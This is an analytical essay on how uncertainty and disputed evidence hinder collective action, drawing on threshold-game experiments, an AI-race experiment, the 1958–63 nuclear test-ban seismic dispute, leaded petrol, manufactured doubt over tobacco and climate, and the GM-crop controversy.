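The first drop occurred in groups that knew the odds, and they did roughly what was best for them on average, even though this meant accepting a 54% chance of disaster. When the threshold could be anywhere from zero to €240, a total of €100 gives the group its highest expected payoff, because every euro spent on safety leaves less to protect. The second drop is harder to defend as prudence, but the evidence for it comes from ten groups per version, and it was not statistically significant once the researchers took account of first proposals and first-round contributions. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown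 unknowns*, other experiments have had mixed results on whether unknown odds do more harm than known ones.

When the threshold was uncertain, a group's first-round contributions predicted its later ones well, but its proposals were a poor guide. The group with the lowest total in the experiment gave €6 in the first round and €26 in total. The best group among those that didn't know the odds gave €14 in the first round and €118 in total. Dannenberg and colleagues think early payments are a credible signal because they cost money, though generous people may also simply give more throughout. The players' own explanations support the signalling account. Of those who didn't know the odds, 40% said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold.

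### A warning halfway through

Better evidence may arrive only after people have started to act. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested the effect of such late evidence with 240 people in Australia, who played a similar ten-round game in groups of six. In three of the four versions, the threshold could at first be anywhere from $0 to $240. In two of those three, players received an unexpected warning before round six that narrowed the range.

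| What players knew about the threshold | Mean total contributed | Groups that reached $120 | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The last column accounts for every place the threshold might fall. The wide warning had no clear effect. The narrow one led players to contribute significantly more in the second half of the game than players who received no warning. It also seems to have helped them avoid disaster, but with ten groups in each version, this could be due to chance.

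Even after the narrow warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. A total of $132 would have made them completely safe and cost each player $22 instead of $20, but only two groups in ten reached it.

Uncertainty did less damage here than in the poker-chip game, where almost every group with a wide range faced certain disaster. One plausible reason is that players who meet repeatedly can respond to what the others have done, though Hurlstone and colleagues caution that the games differ in several ways. AI developers also deal with one another repeatedly, so the one-shot results may be too pessimistic for them.

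### Players with different information

In all of these experiments, the players shared the same uncertainty because they read the same instructions and had no reason to distrust them. People who disagree about AI, however, have seen different evidence or draw different conclusions from it, and few experiments come close to reproducing that kind of disagreement.

In *Crossing the Point of No Return* (2011), Fischbacher, Güth and Levati put 384 students in groups of four and gave each student a number from 3 to 8. A group's threshold was the sum of its four numbers. In some groups, all four players had the same number and knew it. In others, each player saw only her own. Either way, the group would reach the threshold if everyone contributed exactly her own number.

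When falling short cost the players half their earnings, groups with a common number succeeded more often than groups with private numbers, especially when the numbers were low. Players followed their number exactly in 20% of their choices when it was common and in 7% when it was private. The most common strategy with private numbers was to give more than a low number and less than a high one. Players with high numbers may have assumed that the others had seen lower ones and would give less. When falling short cost only 9% of earnings, having a common number made no difference to success.

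Fischbacher and colleagues compare the private numbers to countries' independent views of what they must do. The comparison is loose, because every private number was a correct part of the answer, so no player had grounds to call another's number wrong.

In *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025), two players each decided how much to invest in a project whose threshold was equally likely to be low or high. Each could first buy a private signal that was right 90% of the time. If the signals err independently, two players who both buy one get conflicting evidence 18% of the time.

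Pairs succeeded 27% of the time when signals weren't available, 39% when players could buy them in secret, and 50% when each could see whether the other had bought one. When both players had bought a signal, seeing each other's purchase raised success from 54% to 69%, although neither could see the content of the other's signal. Knowing that a partner had bought a signal seems to have helped players coordinate.

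Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game*, varied what 4,111 participants knew about their group members' knowledge. Cooperation increased when the threshold was common knowledge. Deutchman and colleagues attribute this to players being less unsure what the others would do.

None of these experiments let players argue over whose evidence was sound. A calculation with the 150-chip game suggests how such a dispute could make a group fail. Suppose some of the ten players are convinced that there is no threshold. They expect each chip they contribute to return only €0.05 to them, so if they are self-interested, they contribute nothing. Nobody can contribute more than 20 chips, so reaching 150 takes at least eight believers, and three sceptics are enough to make the group fall short. If there are only two sceptics, the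 believers can still reach 150 by paying just under €10 each to avoid the €15 loss. Disagreement is less dangerous when the people who accept the evidence can make up for those who don't, which isn't possible in an AI race that one developer can make dangerous alone.

### From chips to AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI model must be before it could cause a catastrophe, or how much safety work would be enough to prevent one. This threshold uncertainty is greater than in the experiments, where players knew the range in which the threshold lay. The experiments suggest that a shared belief that AI could be disastrous may produce ambitious joint statements and minor precautions, but not precautions that require large sacrifices. A safety test would help most if developers could use it to determine fairly precisely where to stop.

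Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that uncertainty about the damage did not harm coordination applies less well to AI. In their game, even the smallest possible loss (€10) was more than the cost of a fair share of chips (€6). No player therefore had reason to think the disaster was too mild to be worth preventing, whereas some people do think this about AI.

The number of players matters too. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020), 351 students in China played a game with a known threshold. Exchanging answers to a few yes/no questions raised the success rate from just over 50% to over 90% in groups of three, but only from about 10% to about 20% in groups of 11. A handful of frontier developers should therefore find it easier to coordinate than the nearly 200 countries in climate talks, at least if the threshold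 is clear.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), the experiment closest to AI in its subject, analysed the choices of 338 people playing rival companies in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied the race would lose her earnings, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no less likely to choose unsafe development when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it if their rival had just done so, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect.

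Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned the analyses of rivals' behaviour in advance, so those results need confirming. The players knew the exact risk, and it threatened only the person who took it. If people keep racing under those conditions, agreeing about the danger may not be enough to stop them.

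## How did a dispute over seismic data help keep underground nuclear tests legal?

The governments that tried to ban nuclear testing between 1958 and 1963 constantly challenged each other's evidence, which players in the experiments could not do. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set out to end all nuclear tests but finished with a treaty that banned them only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal, partly because the negotiators could not agree on whether anyone could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Seismologists have since answered that question, so it is possible to measure how wrong each side was.

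Radioactive fallout created pressure to ban nuclear tests. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one man on board died. The Soviet government wanted to ban tests first and arrange monitoring later, because it feared that foreign inspectors would spy. The American government wanted monitoring first, because it feared that a closed society could test in secret. In April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to detect violations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts could not settle a political question, but he accepted in May. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) recounts that the State Department had sent the final proposal without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons. The American government had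 no agreed plan for what to do if Khrushchev accepted.

### An agreement built on one explosion

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. Its members agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the oceans, which can be identified by their sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground test may release none of these, leaving a distant observer with only the seismic waves. The experts had records of just one such explosion, an American test in Nevada called Rainier. Its yield, or explosive energy, was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

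They planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by looking at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should rise first at every station. When rock slips in an earthquake, the ground drops first at some stations. The method requires clear signals from several stations, and the Western experts wanted five.

American physicists calculated that about 650 stations would be needed worldwide to identify 90% of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land stations, which would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more and leave 20 to 100 a year that might need on-site inspection. The experts did not decide whether a country could veto an inspection on its own territory.

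Working together seems to have reduced suspicion. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account released by the CIA, Scoville reports that many American delegates arrived believing that the Soviets planned to test in secret. By the end, all the Western representatives he had asked had changed their minds. The Soviets had pressed for a system that could detect one-kiloton tests, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. They had also accepted control posts on Soviet soil and the principle of inspection.

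This agreement lasted about four months. In October 1958, the United States carried out the Hardtack II tests, which included underground explosions of five kilotons (Logan) and about 20 kilotons (Blanca). Their seismic waves were only about 60% as large as scientists had expected from the Rainier records, and the first movement of the ground was harder to see. American officials discussed the results on 30 December, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. A working group of seismologists had concluded that the Geneva experts' statements about five-kiloton explosions actually applied to explosions closer to 20 kilotons.

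The Americans also lowered their estimate of Rainier's seismic magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, a change smaller than the margin of error of 0.4 either way. Jacobson and Stein report that when American scientists first briefed the Western diplomats in Geneva, neither group thought the new information very significant. It came to look more serious as panels in Washington reviewed it. In January 1959, the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year might be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

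### Two lines through the same data

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. They agreed to do so in November 1959, and scientists from the three countries met in Geneva for another three weeks. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the historian Barth (1998) used the transcripts to reconstruct what went wrong.

The scientists needed to know what seismic magnitude an explosion of a given yield produces. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so each whole step means waves ten times as large. The Americans fitted the data with *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* and the Soviets with *M* = 4.2 + 2/3 log *Y*, where *M* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a one-kiloton test has a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. The table also gives results from two formulas that seismologists fitted decades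 later, after many more tests.

| Formula | 1 kiloton | 5 kilotons | 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 1959 | 3.65 | 4.35 | 4.95 |
| Soviet, 1959 | 4.20 | 4.67 | 5.07 |
| Nevada, fitted by 1981 | 3.92 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| Main Soviet test site, fitted by 1992 | 4.45 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

At one kiloton, the Soviet formula predicts waves about 3.5 times as large as the American formula does, but at 20 kilotons the two predictions are nearly equal. The scientists therefore disagreed most about small explosions, which are the hardest to record.

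The Soviets and Americans reached different formulas largely because they used different readings. The Soviets left out the smaller explosions, two Californian stations with unusually low readings, and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away. There was a scientific case for excluding the stations in that range, because a layer deep in the Earth scatters seismic waves and makes them weak at those distances. But leaving out low readings raised the average. For Blanca, the Soviets got a magnitude of 5.1, while the Americans, who used all the readings, got 4.8.

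Small differences in magnitude matter because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000. The Soviets first estimated 7,400 and then, in their final report, 3,000. If both sides used similar earthquake records, the gap between their formulas should change the count by a factor of about 3.5, which is enough to explain the difference between 25,000 and 7,400 but not the cut to 3,000.

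The delegations also argued over the American seismographs, which the Soviets said did not meet the 1958 specification. The scientists then discovered that its Russian and English texts differed. The Americans built an instrument to fit the Soviet interpretation and installed it in Oklahoma, next to one of the type they had used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the instrument built to the Soviet interpretation showed the first movement much less clearly than the other did. Even so, the Soviet scientists continued to dismiss the Hardtack II data.

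Both formulas turned out to be wrong. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), on monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty, gives the later formulas used in the table. For a one-kiloton test in Nevada, the later formula gives a magnitude almost exactly halfway between the two 1959 estimates. At the main Soviet test site, the same explosion would produce a magnitude of 4.45, higher than even the Soviets had estimated. This comparison is rough, because the scientists of 1959 also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use. A country that cheated could also have muffled the explosion by testing in loose ground, although the surface would probably have caved in. Still, the Americans had based their fears about secret Soviet tests on Nevada rock, and explosions at the Soviet site were much easier to detect.

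They had an early clue in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and the Soviets reported that the waves matched those of a five-kiloton explosion under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter, a RAND Corporation physicist who opposed a test ban, said he did not accept the report because the Soviets had given no confirming details. Richards and Zavales reckon that the report was about right.

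### The big hole

Latter also did much to develop a theory that threatened any ban on underground tests. Edward Teller, a leading promoter of the hydrogen bomb, had asked colleagues to think of ways to hide a test. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. But in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and the waves are far weaker. Latter calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton bomb, 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, might then look like a one-kiloton explosion.

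At the 1959 talks, Latter presented the theory with Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a ban. Bethe had told the 1958 conference that a cavity would not hide an explosion, and now had to admit that his calculations were wrong. He later wrote that he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because the theory implied that the Soviets might cheat on a huge scale. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity would have essentially no effect, and another said it might even strengthen the signal. According to Jacobson and Stein, the Soviets eventually accepted the calculations but said that nobody had shown the method would work in practice, whereas Barth writes that they rejected the theory as speculation.

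The practical objection was sound. American experiments with chemical explosives supported the theory, but the reduction was less than 300-fold. American engineers then planned a cavity for a nuclear explosion of 0.1 kilotons, which they expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building the cavity, even though they didn't need to keep the work secret.

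Secrecy also distorted the American debate. The government did not publicly release Latter's paper until 22 December 1959, partly because it feared teaching the Soviets how to cheat. Until then, people who knew the theory and doubted that a ban could work had to argue from the Hardtack II data, even though the cavity worried them more. Supporters of a ban had not heard about the cavity, so they could not respond to that objection.

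### Twenty inspections or three

The 1959 talks ended with three separate reports. Eisenhower blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts, and the diplomats tried to reach a deal without resolving the disagreement. In February 1960, the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. American experts thought this magnitude corresponded to about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted the limit in March, on condition that everyone also suspended smaller tests, but they did not accept the number of inspections. Richards and Zavales point out that magnitude 4.75 later turned out to correspond to about ten kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site. The limit would therefore have restricted Soviet tests far more than anyone realised.

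By 1961 the Soviets were offering three inspections a year, and the Americans still wanted 20. That autumn the Soviet Union ended an informal testing pause of almost three years with a series of explosions it had evidently been preparing for some time. In December, an American test in New Mexico showed that monitoring could still go badly wrong. Seismologists' standard methods put the explosion about 130 kilometres underground, when it was at about 350 metres. At the depth they calculated, it would have passed for an earthquake. The explosion also lay outside the area that Soviet rules would have let inspectors search.

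Other evidence brought the two sides closer. Records from the 1930s had suggested that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75. Better data reduced the estimate to about 40, and American scientists expected only 10 to 15 events of that size to remain unidentified each year. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections.

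In December, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three on-site inspections a year. He believed the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean said the only figure he had given was eight to ten. Khrushchev later said he felt betrayed when the Americans turned his offer down, and that opposition at home and from China made another concession impossible.

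In the talks that followed, the Americans wanted to discuss what inspectors would be allowed to do before settling how many visits they could make, while the Soviets wanted to settle the number first. James Goodby, who worked on the American proposals, recalled in an interview for ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy, that the official American demand was by then seven or eight visits. He thought the Americans might have accepted five if they had been satisfied with what inspectors could do, but most of his colleagues doubted they could go as low as three. The Senate was unlikely to ratify a treaty on those terms. The talks broke down at the end of January 1963.

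### The ban they could agree on

At the December 1958 meeting of American officials, the Atomic Energy Commission had proposed a more modest treaty that would ban tests in the atmosphere first, because they caused most of the fallout and were easy to detect. Eisenhower offered such a treaty in April 1959, and Khrushchev refused. In August 1962, the United States and Britain presented two drafts, one for a comprehensive ban and one for a partial ban that left out underground tests. The Soviets rejected both. On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would accept the partial ban, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text by 25 July.

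The treaty made no arrangements for monitoring, so each country would watch for violations with its own instruments and none had to admit inspectors. Roughly speaking, the parties banned only the tests they could verify. But they did not insist on perfect verification. The United States launched its first satellites for detecting tests in space only that autumn, and did not expect a full system for another three years.

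The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, supported the treaty on condition that extensive underground testing continued. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Yet Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963.

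Seismologists had found a better way to identify explosions. Seismic events produce waves that travel through the deep Earth and waves that spread along the surface, and the surface waves are much weaker for an explosion than for an earthquake of similar size. At magnitude 4.5 or more, researchers could recognise 90% of events as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be tests. They could identify the rest by comparing the two kinds of wave. By the early 1970s, it was clear that about zero Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year looked like five-kiloton explosions, whereas Romney had told Congress in 1959 that there would be between 100 and 500.

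The seismic dispute was not the cause of all 1,500 tests, since France and China refused to sign even the partial treaty, and a comprehensive ban might have collapsed. Seismologists also improved their methods by studying underground tests, so a ban in 1963 would have given them less to learn from. But Richards and Zavales estimate that the network proposed in 1958, if anyone had built it, would have performed about ten times better than the Americans required. Governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it is still not in force.

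### Did the evidence block the ban?

Richards and Zavales believe doubts about seismology "helped strongly to prevent" a comprehensive ban the American, Soviet and British leaders apparently wanted. Some participants did change their positions in response to evidence. Bethe accepted a theory that damaged his own cause. At the 1958 conference, the Soviets had dropped their estimates of how far away sound waves could reveal a test, after Western scientists analysed more than 200 recordings. The Americans also asked for fewer inspections as their data improved.

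Barth puts more weight on politics. In 1959, every scientist's position on the seismic evidence matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was a good idea. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments, or that the Americans were instructed to disagree. The data were uncertain enough for honest people to interpret them in ways that suited their governments.

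The leaders may also have wanted a ban less than they said. Jacobson and Stein report that Eisenhower saw little security benefit in one and that his administration was deeply divided. Further technical talks suited everyone in the administration because they postponed a decision about how much risk to accept. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the American scientists at the 1959 talks, told Congress in 1960 that the importance of the Hardtack II data had probably been exaggerated. The change those data had made was smaller than scientists' uncertainty about how often small earthquakes occurred. Many of his American colleagues had concluded that the number of inspections was essentially a political question.

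The partial treaty fits both explanations. It exempted underground tests, whose detection was in dispute, but those tests also produced little fallout, and the American military insisted on keeping them. Agreement on the evidence did not guarantee a treaty either. Hardly anyone doubted that atmospheric tests could be detected, yet the Soviets rejected a ban on them in 1959 and again in 1962.

The seismic dispute probably did the most harm in 1959, when it undermined a monitoring system that both sides had accepted the year before. By 1963 the technical disagreement was much smaller, and the talks failed over how many foreign inspectors the Soviet Union would admit. But the Americans wanted inspectors mainly because they could not identify every seismic event from a distance. If seismologists had known in 1959 how to use surface waves to identify them, the two governments might have needed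 few inspections or none, and Soviet fear of spies would have been a much smaller obstacle.

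## Where else has disagreement about evidence delayed action on a technology?

The scientists who argued about underground nuclear tests in 1959 seem to have believed what they said, and both sides had expert seismologists. Disputes over other technologies have been less evenly matched. The companies that sold leaded petrol controlled most of the research on it for about 40 years. Oil companies had much the same evidence about the climate as independent scientists, but publicly cast doubt on it. The dispute over genetically modified crops has continued despite broad scientific agreement that the approved crops are safe to eat, because people also disagree about how much proof a new product needs and who should supply it.

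### A gift of God

In December 1921, engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from knocking, or burning unevenly, which allowed carmakers to build more powerful engines. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz's 1985 account based on government archives, describes how little anyone did to check the danger. In October 1922, a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would probably hang low over busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but the director who would have run them objected that they might take a year. The Surgeon General wrote to the manufacturers instead. Thomas Midgley, who had led the General Motors team, replied that they had seriously considered the possible danger but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

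General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The Bureau agreed not to give newspapers progress reports, and its staff avoided the word "lead" even in internal letters, in case those leaked. A later contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, a veto over what the Bureau published.

In late October 1924, five workers died and 35 fell seriously ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive. The day after the fifth death, the U.S. Bureau of Mines announced that exhaust fumes from leaded gasoline posed little danger to the public. *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that critics of the Bureau's animal experiments, including Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, pointed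 out that it had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline.

The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought that nobody should introduce such a substance until someone had proved it harmless. Most of the public health experts disagreed because they thought it unfair to ban a useful product without proof that it hurt people.

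This dispute was over the burden of proof, which determines who must supply the evidence and what happens in the meantime. More facts would not necessarily have settled it. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, defended leaded petrol in public while secretly advising Ethyl. He wrote privately that he could quite agree with a colleague who wanted to keep lead out of the human body, but he feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. He and Henderson disagreed less about lead than about how much risk a country should accept for the sake of industry.

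Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of eminent scientists. It had about seven months, in which it studied 252 men, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol and others who didn't. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use over many years might cause harm that its study could not have detected. It urged Congress to pay for further research. Congress did not, and Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, carried on the research with industry funding.

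### Normal and natural

In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998) traces the industry's defence to 1925, when Kehoe distinguished conjecture about harm from hard facts and would accept only the facts. Kovarik summarises Kehoe's position as the claims that people absorb lead naturally, that the body can cope with it, that lead is harmless below a certain threshold, and that the public's exposure is far below that threshold. From experiments on human volunteers, Kehoe put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.

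Leaded petrol made it harder to get data on the harm it did. To show that a small dose of lead does harm, researchers need people who have not received it for comparison, and by the 1960s there were hardly any. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall that virtually every American child then had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Researchers could therefore study the effects of lower levels only after the phase-out had begun.

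Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory clean enough to keep it out, which let him distinguish natural lead from industrial lead. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount. Kehoe had measured the normal level of lead in an industrial country and assumed it was natural.

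Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal. He called Patterson woefully ignorant but recommended publication so that other scientists could demolish the argument. Both men testified at a Senate hearing in 1966. Patterson lost research funding, and oil company employees who advised his university pressed his dean to dismiss him. Later measurements of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed his findings.

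Patterson had demonstrated contamination but not illness. Even 1,000 times a tiny amount might have been harmless. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the first American rule to limit lead in petrol on health grounds, thought he was probably right but chose not to rely on his work. They could not convert his results into a limit on lead in petrol, and they feared that a successful attack in court on one famous scientist would defeat the whole rule.

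### Fifty years in America, 96 in Algeria

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut several exhaust gases by 90%, and they chose to do this with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so new cars would need unleaded petrol whatever anyone believed about lead and health. In *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Mielke (2018) describes this as the real reason lead was removed from petrol. Bridbord and Hanson disagree. They argue that older cars would have gone on burning leaded fuel for years, and that countries without converters needed a health argument. They have a stake in that view, but their point about older cars is hard to dispute.

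The health rule had powerful opponents inside the government, including the federal health department, which said there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public. A National Research Council report gave the industry more support, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set it aside because several contributors had ties to oil and lead companies. In October 1973, after environmental lawyers sued, a court gave the EPA 30 days to decide, and the agency issued the rule in December. Judges struck it down in January 1975. In March 1976, the full appeals court restored it, ruling that the Clean Air Act allowed precautions without proof of actual harm.

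The court had shifted the burden of proof before the evidence was complete. Herbert Needleman's study linking lead in children's teeth to poorer performance at school did not appear until 1979, and it did much to establish that low doses were harmful.

The average blood lead level of American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Less lead in paint and food contributed to the fall, but Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of it to less lead in petrol. Other countries took longer to stop using leaded petrol. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) counts 117 that still used it in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021. The programme cites an estimate that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

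The industry's control of research cannot explain all of this delay. Mielke points out that before the 1940s, nobody could measure lead in small enough quantities to understand its effects on health and the environment. But the 1926 committee had asked for independent research to continue, and the measurements that discredited Kehoe's baseline came 39 years later, from a scientist who was studying meteorites. If Congress had funded that research, the answer might have come a decade or two sooner.

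### From cigarettes to carbon dioxide

Kehoe's critics lacked data, but by the early 1950s independent scientists were publishing strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. In January 1954, tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers that disputed the evidence and promised to fund research. The companies became the model for manufactured doubt, a tactic that *The science of spin* also attributes to makers of asbestos, opioids and the insecticide DDT. A tobacco executive later wrote, "Doubt is our product." For 50 years, according to Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty*, the companies employed scientists to say, sometimes under oath, that they did not find the evidence against cigarettes conclusive. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration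 power to regulate cigarettes until 2009.

The campaign may also have damaged trust in science in general. *The Policy Dystopia Model* argues that news reports about a scientific "controversy" over tobacco led some people to conclude that anyone can find a study to support any position. People who believe that have little reason to listen to scientists about other dangers.

Some of the people who worked with the tobacco industry later disputed climate science. The physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute money for medical research from 1979. In 1984 he became the founding chairman of the George C. Marshall Institute, which later challenged the evidence for global warming. In 1998 he wrote the covering letter for the Oregon Petition, which denied there was convincing evidence of dangerous warming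 and eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, few of them from climate scientists. The same year, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory partly as the public recognising "uncertainties in climate science".

Historians can measure ExxonMobil's private knowledge of global warming better than any other company's. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every temperature forecast they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. They found 16, and company scientists had produced 12 of them, mostly with academic colleagues. The forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent forecasts of the period.

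Supran and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if it matched the later warming within the statistical margin of error. Ten of the 16 forecasts did, or 63%. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast, and counting each graph or table once raises the share to ten of 12, or 83%. Because a forecast with a wide margin passes this test easily, they also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no warming. The company's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

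Company scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 2000, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2007, ExxonMobil still said on its website that it was very difficult to determine objectively whether people were causing recent climate changes. *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* found that ExxonMobil did not recognise a link between fossil fuels and climate change in its annual reports until 2018, and then only weakly.

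Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against fossil fuel companies and supported campaigns against them, but anyone can check the forecasts against recorded temperatures. A more important qualification is that five of the 12 documents were articles in the scientific literature. ExxonMobil's executives were publicly disputing what the company's own scientists had published, not hiding a secret discovery.

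### Does doubt change minds or laws?

In an experiment with about 2,000 Americans, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) tested how messages of scientific agreement and doubt compete. Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, and their estimates of the scientific consensus rose by about 20 percentage points. Others saw the claims of the Oregon Petition, and their estimates fell by about nine points. When participants saw both, the two messages cancelled each other out. Readers who see the evidence and the doubt together may therefore keep their original views, which is enough for someone who wants to prevent action.

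It is less clear that such beliefs affect policy. *Turning the tables on industry narratives* argues that correcting people's view of what scientists think also increases their support for action. But when Večkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the consensus message on more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, it corrected their estimates and made them slightly more worried, without directly increasing their support for public action. *Competing with big business*, a randomised experiment on alcohol and sugary drinks, found limited evidence that warning people in advance about an industry's tactics added anything to ordinary arguments for regulation.

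Nobody has shown how much manufactured doubt delayed climate laws. The companies that paid for it also lobbied and gave money to politicians, so researchers can't easily separate the effects. Exxon circulated a forecast of global warming to its managers in 1982. *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism* (Schmidt, 2010) reported at the end of 2010 that energy bills were stuck in Congress and that world leaders had failed to negotiate binding cuts in Copenhagen. Congress passed its first large climate law in 2022, 40 years after Exxon's forecast, and repealed much of it in 2025.

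Opinion surveys could also miss a campaign's effect on laws. If a bill needs 60 of 100 senators, a campaign can block it by giving a few of them a respectable reason to vote no, without persuading most of the public. Similarly, three sceptics out of ten were enough to make the group fail in the 150-chip game.

### Two rules for an unproven crop

American farmers began planting GM soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996. US regulators treated most of these crops much like conventional ones, on the principle that a food's safety depends on what is in it, not on how it was bred. European law required approval for every GM crop because of how it was made.

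In March 1996, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The disease had nothing to do with GM crops, but when the first big shipments of those crops reached Europe, many Europeans were unwilling to accept another official assurance about food. From October 1998, the European Union (EU) approved no new GM products for more than five years, and several governments banned crops that the EU had already approved.

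The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006, a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay by suspending approvals, and that the national bans lacked a proper basis because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed those crops and found no grounds for banning them. The panel ruled on whether governments had followed the procedure they had agreed to, not on whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval in advance.

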